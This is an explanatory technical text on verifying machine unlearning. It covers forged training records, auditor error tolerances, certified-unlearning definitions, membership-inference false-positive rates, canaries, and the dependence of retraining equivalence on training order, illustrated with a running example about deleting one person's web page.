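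Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the method to answer accusations that a model was trained on a particular example. When the accuser cites a membership inference test, the model's owner replies with a record that omits the example. By sharing substitutes between examples, they cut the computation by a factor of about 1,000. They also extended the method to training with randomly flipped images and with momentum, a common modification of the update rule. They reported valid records for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

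Kong and colleagues reconstructed a model from the substitute minibatches and counted how often membership inference attacks gave the same result on it as on the original model. These percentages measure that agreement, not how many records would pass a strict check at every step. A perfect attack would give different results every time, because the deleted example is in only one of the two training sets. The agreement therefore reflects the weakness of the attacks as well as the closeness of the models. It was highest, at 99.9% for MNIST and 95.7% for CIFAR-10, with two attacks designed to avoid false positives. An attack that seldom identifies anything as training data will seldom give different results on two similar models.

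Kong and colleagues argue that a plausible record is enough to defend the owner because it raises reasonable doubt about the accusation. This may be true in a courtroom where the accuser has to prove the case. But a company that tells Marta it has deleted her page is making the claim itself, and a merely plausible record doesn't prove that the page was deleted.

### Why unusual examples are harder to replace

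The same paper proves that its method fails for some outliers. In logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no label, the gradient for an example is the input $x$ multiplied by the prediction error, $(s(w^\top x) - y)\,x$, where $s$ converts a score into a probability. If Marta's page has a feature that no retained page has, the retained inputs and their gradients all lie in a subspace Γ that excludes her page. With one example per minibatch, no retained page can then reproduce her page's gradient unless the model already predicts her page's label perfectly.

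The argument extends to larger minibatches, because any average of gradients in Γ is also in Γ. If her page $x_1$, with label $y_1$, appears once in a minibatch of $b$ examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the matching error is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\big|s(w^\top x_1)-y_1\big|\;\mathrm{dist}(x_1,\Gamma)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a minibatch of 100 and a distance of 2, the matching error is at least $10^{-4}$ when the model's prediction is off by 0.5. The bound falls to $2 \times 10^{-8}$ once training has reduced the prediction error to 0.0001. An outlier of this kind never has an exact replacement, but the discrepancy can be very small if the minibatch is large and the model has learned the example well.

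Kong and colleagues see this as a privacy problem because people with unusual data, such as members of minority groups, remain exposed to membership inference. But it helps those people when they request deletion, since a company would find it harder to fake a training record that omits their data.

In 2024, Binchi Zhang and three co-authors argued in *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* that a dishonest provider could get past existing checks. However, Suliman and colleagues found that the paper's method had matching errors similar to those of the earlier method.

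### Whether an auditor should accept any error

Baluta and colleagues had already challenged the assumption behind these experiments in 2023. They argued that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so recomputing a step with the same random seed, software and hardware should give exactly the same weights, and any difference is evidence of tampering. Under this rule, a company has to find a minibatch of the remaining examples that reproduces the recorded update exactly. They also gave conditions that an auditor can check at a particular set of saved weights. If the conditions hold, no such minibatch exists.

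According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's analysis showed that existing methods could not exactly forge the training records used in the earlier experiments. The earlier results and Baluta's could both be right about the same records because they allowed different tolerances for error. Dixit and colleagues add that, in Baluta's analysis, even small rounding errors can grow during training, making a run on substitute minibatches even more likely to drift from the recorded weights.

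Suliman and colleagues agree that a zero tolerance would expose these forgeries, but they consider it unrealistic as a general rule because the original hardware may not be available. They trace much of the error in honest recomputation to auto-tuning, in which the software times several ways of performing an operation and chooses the fastest. This choice can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. With auto-tuning off, recomputing LeNet's training on the same graphics processor gave zero error. Between two processors, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, the error was about $10^{-6}$, larger than the $10^{-7}$ they found with auto-tuning on.

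### Measuring honest errors

To find out how much error an auditor should tolerate, Suliman and colleagues trained four networks, recomputed every step ten times and recorded the largest discrepancy. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it was about $10^{-8}$ for LeNet and no more than $10^{-6}$ for the transformer, the type of network used in language models. Changing the minibatch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the errors by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not consistently have larger errors.

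Numerical precision had a clearer effect. The table gives the largest honest errors in mixed-precision training with two 16-bit formats. Bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits than the other format.

| Network and data | Weights | Honest error, float16 | Honest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, Adult (tabular data) | 1,601 | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
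| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Transformer, IMDB (text) | 657,758 | $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | – |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

They then tested the published forging methods against these figures. When the forger had to replace every example in a minibatch, the matching errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16, they were 100 times the largest honest error. An auditor who had measured honest errors beforehand would reject such a record.

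For LeNet in 32-bit training, this implies matching errors of at least about $10^{-4}$, well above the $10^{-6}$ that Thudi and colleagues reported. Differences in minibatch size and stage of training may explain part of the gap. An error of $10^{-6}$ is still 100 times what LeNet produces when an honest company and an auditor use the same processor, but about the same as what it produces when they use different processors with auto-tuning off. The best matches from 2021 could therefore fail a reasonable check based on same-processor error but pass one that allows for different processors.

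### Replacing a single example

Deleting Marta's page would require replacing only one example in each affected minibatch, which is easier. Suliman and colleagues found that matching errors in this case ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the example and the stage of training. The errors came closest to honest ones in bfloat16 with minibatches of 100, where some were the same size.

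The best predictor of the matching error was the model's loss on the example being replaced. When the loss is low, the example contributes little to the update, and the forger can substitute another low-loss example. When the loss is high, as it often is early in training, a suitable replacement is hard to find. Visual similarity between the images didn't predict the matching error. The bound for outliers also rises with the loss, because it is proportional to the prediction error.

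The company has to replace every step that used the page, including those that are hard to match. In Kong and colleagues' full MNIST runs, training made 20 passes through the data in 12,000 steps, so each image appeared in 20 steps. One of those steps was in the first pass, when the model had learned little. An auditor who recomputes the whole record therefore has a good chance of finding at least one large error.

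Spot checks are much weaker. If the auditor recomputes 100 of the 12,000 steps at random, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 altered steps in the sample is about 15%. With 1,000 steps, the chance rises to about 82%, but the auditor would still miss the forgery if the errors at the sampled steps were small. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the largest updates first, but call this a heuristic. If a language model sees Marta's page only once during training, the auditor has only one altered step to find.

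The auditor also has to choose a tolerance without knowing exactly how large an honest company's errors would be. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures errors of $10^{-8}$ on an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance there. An honest company that trained on a V100 would fail, because errors between the two processors can reach $10^{-6}$. Raising the tolerance to pass that company would also let less exact forgeries pass. The auditor needs to consider the length of the training steps too, because a step shorter than the tolerance can pass whatever data the company lists.

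OPEN-1B, which appeared after Suliman and colleagues wrote, used training that can be reproduced bit for bit. Such training avoids this trade-off and makes Baluta's strict rule practical. Most existing models lack that guarantee, and an auditor cannot add it after training.

### Exact matches made from impossible data

At zero tolerance, a forger could still try to construct new examples instead of searching for substitutes among the retained ones. Suliman and colleagues prove that this fails for minibatches of one, using the structure of a network's first layer. The gradient for each weight in that layer is an input value multiplied by an error signal. The gradient for the corresponding bias, a constant added to the unit's input, is the error signal alone. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient recovers the input value as long as the error signal is not zero, so the gradient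 of a single example identifies that example.

Averaging removes this protection. With $b$ examples of $d$ input values each, the forger has $db$ numbers to adjust. The match is exact if the inputs to the $d_1$ units of the first layer and that layer's weight gradient both stay the same, which takes $d_1 b$ and $d_1 d$ equations respectively. The condition for exact matches, $db > d_1(d+b)$, means that there are more unknowns than equations.

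Suliman and colleagues demonstrated this with 32 MNIST digits and a network with eight hidden units, which gives 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. The altered minibatch reproduced the update with an error of about $10^{-7}$, small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. However, the solutions still need not be valid images, and an auditor who inspects the data can reject invalid ones immediately. Trying every valid minibatch is infeasible even for small images.

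Forging text would probably be harder still, because a forged document has to consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and the auditor would expect it to look like something a person wrote.

Real substitutes, by contrast, look normal, and Kong and colleagues found that their forged records used the retained examples about as evenly as ordinary training does. An auditor would therefore have to detect these forgeries from the matching errors. With the methods published so far, using real data tends to leave large errors, while constructing data to remove the errors produces inputs that could not have been in the dataset. Nobody has proved that a better method couldn't avoid both problems.

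### How rare matching data are

Dixit and colleagues approached the question in 2025 by calculating how much of the space of possible examples would match a given update. Their tolerance applies to gradients, so this section writes it as $\tau_g$; multiplying it by the learning rate gives the corresponding difference in weights. For linear regression, they consider inputs of $d$ numbers within a distance $R$ of the origin, with labels between $-R$ and $R$. If the original gradient is not zero and $d$ is greater than 1, the fraction of this space that matches is at most

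$$\frac{d}{d-1}\cdot\frac{\tau_g}{R^2}$$

The bound comes from the fraction of labels that match for each candidate input. For an input $z$, the matching labels fill an interval no longer than $2\tau_g/\lVert z\rVert$, out of a total range of $2R$, so the fraction is at most $\tau_g/(R\lVert z\rVert)$. The average of $1/\lVert z\rVert$ over all inputs is $d/((d-1)R)$, which gives the bound. For inputs the size of an MNIST image ($d = 784$), with $R = 1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight tolerance of $10^{-8}$, $\tau_g$ is $10^{-6}$ and at most about one possible example in a million matches.

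This upper limit is generous because it leaves out the requirement that the substitute's gradient also point in nearly the right direction. When Dixit and colleagues include that requirement, the fraction shrinks in proportion to $\tau_g^d$ for small tolerances. In the same example, with an original gradient of length 1, the fraction is below $10^{-4500}$.

Drawing examples at random would never produce a match under those conditions, because the exact matches form curves with no volume, but solving for one algebraically might produce it immediately. A linear model with weights (1, 1), given an example with input (1, 2) and label 1, predicts 3, so the error is 2 and the gradient is (2, 4). Doubling the input to (2, 4) and setting the label to 5 gives a prediction of 6 and an error of 1, so the gradient is again (2, 4). Adding a bias term to the model rules out this particular trick, because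 the bias gradient equals the error, which is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

For more general smooth losses, the volume of matching data is at most $C\,\tau_g^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the largest number of independent directions in which an example can change while barely affecting its gradient. The constant $C$ depends on the loss and the region of data considered, and it can be very large. For a fixed tolerance, the bound can grow without limit as $d$ increases, so it is informative only if the tolerance shrinks as $d$ grows.

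Larger minibatches also weaken the bound. If one example in a minibatch of $B$ needs replacing, the bound grows in proportion to $B^{(d-r)/2}$, and as $B$ goes to infinity, any example can serve as the replacement. Under the 2021 forgeability theorem, large minibatches also make forging easier.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that forgers would have to use highly atypical data, which statistical tests could detect. This is reasonable for constructed examples, but their probability bounds, like the existence theorem of 2021, don't suit text that people copy around the web. An exact copy of Marta's page would have zero volume in their sense and still match her page perfectly. Their analysis also covers only one step at a time, so it leaves open whether a forger could allow an error at one step and correct it later.

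Work up to 2025 suggests that an auditor has the advantage if they have the full record, know what honest errors look like and recompute every step. This is less certain for a single deletion from a large language model. None of the experiments used a network with more than six million weights, and developers commonly train language models in bfloat16 with very large minibatches, which both make one missing page harder to detect. Making training exactly reproducible would help the auditor more than adjusting the tolerance in any way.

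### Why the final weights are still not enough

All of these defences depend on the training record. Baluta's conditions apply to a particular set of saved weights and the examples that could have produced the next update. Suliman and colleagues' comparison requires consecutive saved weights and the minibatch listed for the step between them. Dixit and colleagues calculate which data match a known gradient at known weights. An auditor who holds only the final weights θ does not have the weights from which the last step began.

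The auditor could compute the gradient of the loss on Marta's page at θ. This would show how further training on the page would change the model, but not whether earlier training had used it. A small gradient might mean that the model learned the information from the page, or from the newsletter and the directory.

Keeping the record also takes a lot of storage. A model with 1.6 billion weights takes 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 320 terabytes. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing every step may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data. A dishonest company doesn't need to forge a record if the auditor accepts the final weights alone.

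## What a single finished model reveals about its training data

An auditor who has only the final weights can still find evidence of what the model was trained on. If Marta's date of birth appears only on her page and the model completes it reliably, the page was probably in the training data. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model trained without the page would also complete the date, which the auditor can't learn from the final model alone. Certified unlearning, the strictest form of approximate unlearning, is also defined by comparing models that the auditor never sees.

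### A guarantee about an algorithm

The idea began as certified removal, in work on linear classifiers. It requires that after a deletion, nobody can distinguish the model from one that never saw the deleted data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gave the version that later papers treat as standard.

Let $A$ be the learning algorithm and $\bar{A}$ the unlearning algorithm. $\bar{A}$ receives the forget set $F$, the trained model $A(D)$ and some stored information about the data, $T(D)$. Sekhari and colleagues want $T(D)$ to be a small summary, although *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that it could be the entire dataset. The two algorithms together are (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$ of a given size, every forget set of at most $m$ examples and every collection $W$ of possible models,

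$$\Pr[\bar{A}(F, A(D), T(D)) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{A}(\emptyset, A(R), T(R)) \in W] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The left side describes a company that trains on everything and then deletes $F$. The right side describes a company that trains on the retain set and then runs the unlearning algorithm with nothing to delete.

That last step avoids a problem with an earlier definition, which compared the unlearned model directly with the output of the learning algorithm. Under that definition, companies had to add random noise to every model they trained, even if no deletion request ever came. Sekhari and colleagues move the randomness into $\bar{A}$. As a result, the definition alone no longer guarantees a useful model, because an unlearning algorithm that ignored its inputs and always returned zeros would satisfy it with ε = δ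 = 0.

They therefore also measure *deletion capacity*, the number of examples an algorithm can delete while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, their algorithm can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ of $n$ examples from a model with $d$ weights. Methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete about $n/d^{1/2}$. With 10,000 weights, the divisor is 10 instead of 100. This result does not cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

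The definition limits how well any test can tell edited models from retrained ones, however much computing power the test uses. Let $W$ be the set of all models that a test flags as "edited, not retrained". If the test wrongly flags 5% of the retrained models, and ε is 0.3 and δ is 0.00005, it can flag at most $0.05 \times e^{0.3} + 0.00005$, or about 6.8%, of the edited ones. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that protecting against such a knowledgeable attacker can be overkill, and proposes a weaker definition based on the state of the system after the deletion.

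Both sides of the inequality are probabilities over many runs, but a finished model comes from one run. Suppose two companies each receive a deletion request and deliver the same model, which has a single weight of 0.3. The first company retrained honestly, and another run would have given a different weight. The second used a program that always returns exactly 0.3 after a deletion request and leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Retraining satisfies the definition perfectly. The second company's program fails it for every ε and every δ below 1, because it returns 0.3 with certainty, while retraining returns exactly 0.3 with probability zero.

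### What a weight of 0.3 is worth

An observed weight can still be statistical evidence. Suppose retrained weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the company's unlearning algorithm produces weights that follow N(μ,1). The likelihood ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts the observed weight $w$ than the other does:

$$\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(w)}{p_{\text{retrained}}(w)} = e^{\mu w - \mu^2/2}$$

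If μ is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 gives a ratio of $e^{0.025}$, or about 1.025, so the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the company retrained or edited. The better an unlearning algorithm is, the less an auditor can learn from any single output about whether the company used it. The algorithm here meets the definition with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00005.

If μ is 5, the ratio is $e^{-11}$, so a weight of 0.3 favours retraining by a factor of about 60,000. At ε = 0.3 this algorithm would need a δ of about 0.99, which is effectively no guarantee. If an auditor knew that the company had either retrained or used this algorithm, and had run the chosen procedure only once, the auditor could be confident that it had retrained. This would still not be proof, and it would be evidence only against the N(5,1) algorithm. A company that kept its original model, with weights distributed as N(0.2,1), would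 be just as likely to get a weight of 0.3 as one that retrained.

The factor of 60,000 also disappears if the company chose which run to show. A dishonest company that ran the N(5,1) algorithm a million times would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one weight of 0.3 or less. It could also type 0.3 into the file. Nobody could afford a million runs of a large model, but weaker tests can be beaten with far fewer. If a badly unlearned model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one of ten independent attempts will pass 89% of the time. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present verification results selectively, and cite work in which the same model passed one test and failed another.

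A single model can be enough to identify the algorithm that produced it, but only if the auditor knows the distributions of both edited and retrained models. With 10,000 independent weights, each shifted by 0.1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an edited model would average 50, which is ample for identification. For a real network, the only known way to learn what retrained models look like is to retrain some.

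### Membership inference and its false-positive rate

Membership inference has the same difficulty. A typical test measures the model's loss on Marta's page and classifies the page as training data if the loss is unusually low. More refined tests compute a likelihood ratio, as in the example above. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a test would have to show to convince a judge.

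The null hypothesis is that the company collected the page but left it out of training. The false-positive rate is then how often the test would flag a model trained without the page. Researchers can measure this rate in a laboratory by training many small models with and without an example. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

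Many papers instead run the test on other documents known to be absent from the training data and measure the fraction it flags. This varies the document and keeps the model fixed, but measuring the false-positive rate requires keeping the document fixed and varying the model. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two rates are unrelated. Suppose a model that never saw Marta's page has a loss on it of 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the rest, while its loss on every other unseen page is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 50% for Marta's page, but the rate measured on the other pages is zero.

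Choosing the other documents more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Articles published after the model's training cutoff mention new events, and a model may respond to them differently for that reason alone. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them only supports claims about data from that short period, and the company may have collected the source in question much earlier. An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it, but publication affects what other people write. A model trained without any of the *Harry Potter* books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to another name J. K. Rowling might have picked, because the web is full of pages about him. The newsletter would have the same effect on Marta's phone number.

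Zhang and colleagues are concerned with accusations that a company used someone's data. A company that says it has deleted Marta's page would cite a test that found nothing, so it also matters how often the test misses pages that were used. Suppose it flags 20% of models trained with the page and 5% of models trained without it. A positive result quadruples the odds that the page was used. A negative result multiplies the odds of non-use by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Weak tests like this are common, and companies that rely on them easily get negative results.

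### Evidence prepared in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on someone's data. The first requires the owner to plant a *canary*, a random string with no other purpose. Suppose Marta had hidden a random nine-digit code in her page before the company collected it. An auditor could then compare the model's loss on her code with its loss on the other possible codes, or on a large sample of them. If the real code is among the $k$ with the lowest loss out of a set $\mathcal{X}$, the false-positive rate satisfies

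$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The proof needs no retrained models. For any given model, at most $k$ codes can occupy the lowest $k$ places, and if the model never encountered Marta's code, her random choice was independent of the model. A threshold at the lowest 1% therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, even if the model behaves strangely on some codes. The code must be random and must not be copied elsewhere, so it is a good idea to hide it in the page's source.

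Canaries can also expose clumsy unlearning. Gradient ascent could push the loss on Marta's code above that of nearly every alternative. If a model never trained on the code, its loss is as unlikely to fall in the highest 1% as in the lowest 1%. But an ordinary rank proves little, because the company could have removed the code and trained on the rest of the page, or adjusted the model until the code's rank looked ordinary.

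Watermarks work on a similar principle. The owner uses a secret random key to favour some words over others throughout a text, and a model trained on enough of it learns the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The third kind of evidence is extraction, in which the model reproduces the data itself. If an auditor tries a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, and the set of plausible answers $\mathcal{U}$ is large with all answers about equally likely beforehand, the chance of getting the right answer by accident is roughly $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. An eighty-year range contains about 29,000 dates, so ten prompts would produce Marta's date of birth by chance about 0.03% of the time. If the prompts reveal her birth year, the figure rises to nearly 3%.

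For long passages, there are so many plausible answers that Zhang and colleagues treat the false-positive rate as practically zero, and they report that existing extraction studies found no false positives. However, when Liu and colleagues later deleted every exact copy of a passage and retrained the model, it could often still complete the passage. Extracting a passage is therefore good evidence that its contents were somewhere in the data, but weaker evidence that the company used a particular document.

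All three methods can support Marta if she accuses the company of using her page, but none lets the company prove that it didn't.

### Certification without a retrained model

A company without retrained models for comparison might hope to use a well-designed set of tests instead. Yang and Yeung tried this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026), using language models small enough to retrain so that they could check the tests themselves. They took nine open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, and trained them further on invented facts, some to be forgotten later and some to be kept. For comparison, they repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten. With five random seeds per model, they had 45 cases and 820 unlearned candidates.

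Retraining was a noisy standard. For one case in each family, Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining in independent runs and compared the losses on individual facts. A difference of one nat in loss changes the probability the model gives the answer by a factor of 2.7. In the median family, 10% of the differences between these runs exceeded 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family, 10% exceeded 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. An auditor with a single retrained model could easily mistake this variation for a failure to unlearn.

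A common score for unlearning compares the candidate's answers with those of a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Candidates that scored well still gave the supposedly forgotten facts about 17 times too much probability when the questions were reworded, so the score rewarded models for suppressing answers to the expected questions rather than removing the knowledge.

Yang and Yeung then built a certificate that needs no retrained model. It has three parts:

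- The candidate must not find the forgotten facts easier than comparable invented facts that no model has ever seen.
- Its loss on the facts to keep must be at most 0.5 nats.
- After relearning the forgotten facts, it must end up close to the original model.

Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but when Yang and Yeung applied the certificate to the 45 retrained models, only 1 passed. Even the original models, which had learned all the facts, met the limit on retained facts in only 4 cases. The thresholds were so strict that a company that had honestly retrained would almost always have failed.

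The first part worked better alone. It compares the candidate's losses with those of the base model, from before any of the invented facts were added, so that general damage to the model doesn't look like forgetting. On held-out test questions, it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. But it needs enough comparison facts to work. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. That is too large to reject anything when testing 20 candidates at once, so the test rejected none of the 820. A company could report that result as a perfect score, even though no candidate could have failed. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498.

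Candidates that passed had not necessarily forgotten. Only 28% of them matched the never-learned facts to within the median retraining noise.

To test whether someone could fake unlearning, Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens that make up the forgotten answers. This left all the knowledge intact until the last step of the calculation. The model still passed every output-based test in 12 of the 45 cases, including a stricter test that compared it with the retrained model. Access to the weights would expose the trick. A little retraining would too, because the suppressed model relearns the answers at once.

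Ordinary unlearning methods also left knowledge behind. The first part of the certificate rejected between 77% and 87% of the candidates from methods that optimise a loss on chosen phrasings, including gradient ascent. Methods that edit the weights more directly forgot across different phrasings, but damaged the facts they were meant to keep. One of these, task-vector negation, trains a copy of the base model on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. The comparison somewhat supports the inherency position for common loss-based methods, although the direct edits also use gradients to find the change they subtract.

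When the thresholds were set from the retrained model's results, with tolerances based on retraining noise, 38 candidates passed in 15 cases. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest and the tolerance therefore loosest. Only four passed when the tightest family's tolerance was applied to all. Setting thresholds this way also requires the retrained model that the certificate was supposed to replace.

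Yang and Yeung prove that part of this problem has no technical fix. Under their theorem's assumptions, a procedure without access to a retrained model can choose a properly unlearned candidate in every case only if the available measurements determine how much of the information to be removed a retrained model would still contain. The proof resembles Radić and colleagues' argument about identical models that need different deletions. Two companies could have identical candidates and test results even though only one kept a newsletter with the phone number, and the procedure would have to make the same choice for both.

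In TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, a retrained model can partly predict the forgotten answers from the style of the others. Its losses on them are between about 0.5 and 2, compared with around 8 on unrelated new questions. The test used those new questions as its baseline, so every candidate seemed to retain too much, and all 16 were rejected in each of three runs. The theorem doesn't rule out that an auditor could succeed by inspecting the weights or knowing how the company trained the model, but an auditor who has only the model's answers to Marta's questions can't tell what those answers should be.

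### Different scores from the same weights

A published unlearning score can also change while the trained weights stay the same. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network with a stored mean and variance. The network collects these statistics from the images passing through it, and gradient steps never adjust them. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (Shen and Li, September 2026) tested how much these statistics affect the scores of checkpoints (saved copies of models) that other researchers had released.

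They first reproduced the published scores of 263 checkpoints. For 221 of these, they kept the trained weights unchanged and recalculated the normalisation statistics ten times from different samples of the retained images. They counted a score as changed only if all ten recalculations raised it by more than 1.2 percentage points, the typical spread between random seeds in the main release. By that rule, accuracy on the removed images changed for 47 checkpoints. One released model had passed its benchmark because its accuracies on removed and unseen images differed by 4.1 points, within the limit of 5. After recalculation, the difference was 5.7 points and the model failed. Only 12 such reversals held up against the published scores, and only two of those also exceeded the effect of recalculating statistics for models from which nothing had been removed.

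The larger changes came from statistics that no longer suited the weights, because unlearning had changed the weights and either left the statistics unchanged or updated them along the way. Traces of the removed images in the old statistics had a smaller effect. Shen and Li tested this on 20 checkpoints by recalculating the statistics from 8,000 images and replacing some retained images with removed ones. Accuracy rose by 0.015 percentage points when removed images made up the same share as in the original training data, and by 0.057 points when all the removed images were included.

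In a second test, Shen and Li looked for a difference between removed and unseen images that came from the statistics alone. As a control, they compared pairs of statistics calculated only from retained images, where any such difference had to be a false alarm. They had decided beforehand that at most one of the eight controls could give a positive result. Four did, so they made no claim. The contrast in the real comparison was about 30 times larger than in the controls, but it almost perfectly followed the gap between how each model already treated removed and retained images, as an explanation that does not involve surviving data would predict. Without the controls, the test would have seemed to reveal surviving data. Zhang and colleagues' demand for a known false-positive rate is meant to prevent this mistake.

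Membership inference did not help the auditors either. The standard attack had a median accuracy of 51.8% on the main release, where guessing gives 50%. Shen and Li had set 55% as the minimum accuracy worth interpreting, so they call the result unreadable instead of counting it as evidence of forgetting.

These findings apply to image models with batch normalisation. Most language models use other kinds of normalisation that store no such statistics. But an auditor of the affected models needs more than the trained weights to reproduce a score, and the releases did not record how their statistics were computed.

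### Looking for change inside the model

Since outputs are easy to manipulate, an auditor might look at the calculations that produce them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) demonstrates two deceptions in image classifiers that take little computation, and proposes a test of the model's internal calculations to catch them. The first deception, for requests to remove a whole class, retrains only the final layer so that the model appears confused about that class. The second, for requests to remove particular images, adds a lookup table and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When the system receives a listed image, it returns the prediction for another image of the same class that was not in the training data. On average, tests based on outputs accepted the first deception 97.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

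The internal test runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on equal numbers of forgotten and retained images. For each image, it measures four changes between the models: which internal units respond most strongly, how far the overall pattern of activity turns, which other images have similar patterns, and how closely images of the same class surround it. Changes on the retained images show how much the whole model drifted, so the test measures how much more the model changed on the forgotten images. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. The company passes if at least two of the four measurements exceed that level.

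Zhou and colleagues tried the test with full retraining, SISA and four approximate methods. It gave the correct verdict in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, and rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptions, respectively. The test did much better than the output tests, but it relies on additional assumptions. The auditor needs the original model, the forget set, matching retained data and further reference images. The auditor must also be able to read the model's internal activity, and trust that the software reports this activity accurately and from the model actually in service. Zhou and colleagues also keep the test's settings and measurements secret from the company.

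The original model matters most here because the test detects a difference between two models. A company could create the difference it needed by supplying a doctored "original". A change in how the model treats the forgotten examples also doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. RMU, which scrambles internal activity on such examples, would produce a large change by design, whether or not an attacker could still recover the knowledge. An honest company could fail the test if the retain set contains near-copies of the deleted example, because retraining without that example may change the model's treatment of it no more than its treatment of any other.

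The experiments on individual images removed 10% of the training data at a time, but Marta's request concerns one page, and the test as defined cannot confirm the deletion of a single example. With one forgotten and one retained example, the labels can be assigned in only two ways, so half of the shuffles reproduce the observed difference exactly. The company would fail the test even if it had retrained the model from scratch.

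## Why matching a retrained model depends on training order

Retrain equivalence is hard to check, and for the unlearning methods that use the least compute it can also be impossible to achieve, because developers train language models in stages. A model first learns from a large body of general text, then from examples of instructions and answers, and then from data meant to make it safer or better at reasoning. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the same data in a different order lead to different weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Jiatong Yu and three colleagues at Princeton argue that this dependence on order prevents some unlearning methods from matching a retrained model.

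The methods in question are *local*, meaning they update the model using only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is local, as are negative preference optimization (NPO), which takes smaller steps as the model's probability for a forgotten answer falls below its original value, and SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model. Gradient difference isn't local, because it also uses retained examples. Local methods are attractive because deleting Marta's page takes the same amount of computation however much other data the company trained on.

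### The same data in two orders

In the one-weight model from earlier, the weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards an example. The training data are two examples, a 1 that the company keeps and a 3 that it must later forget. To unlearn the 3, the company takes one step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, which adds $w-3$ to the weight $w$.

| Order of training | Weight after training | After the ascent step | Retrained on the 1 alone |
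|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, then 1 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The ascent step exactly reverses a training step towards 3, so it works if the 3 came last. If the 3 came first, the later step towards 1 had already halved its effect, so the same update overshoots. A learning rate of 3/7 would bring this second model to 0.5, but would leave the first at about 1.21. No single combination of learning rate and number of steps brings both models to 0.5.

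The ascent step also doubled the gap between the two models, from 0.5 to 1. Another step would double it again.

### The theorem

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with many weights. Each training stage has inputs $X$ and labels $y$, and picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the new weights close to $\theta_{\text{prev}}$, the weights from the previous stage, with a strength set by $\mu > 0$. One model trains on dataset $A$ and then $B$, and the other trains on $B$ and then $A$. Both then run gradient ascent on the same forget set of $k$ examples, with inputs $X_U$ and labels $y_U$.

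An ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta-y_U)$ to the weights. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, the labels cancel. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, the difference after $t$ steps is therefore

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

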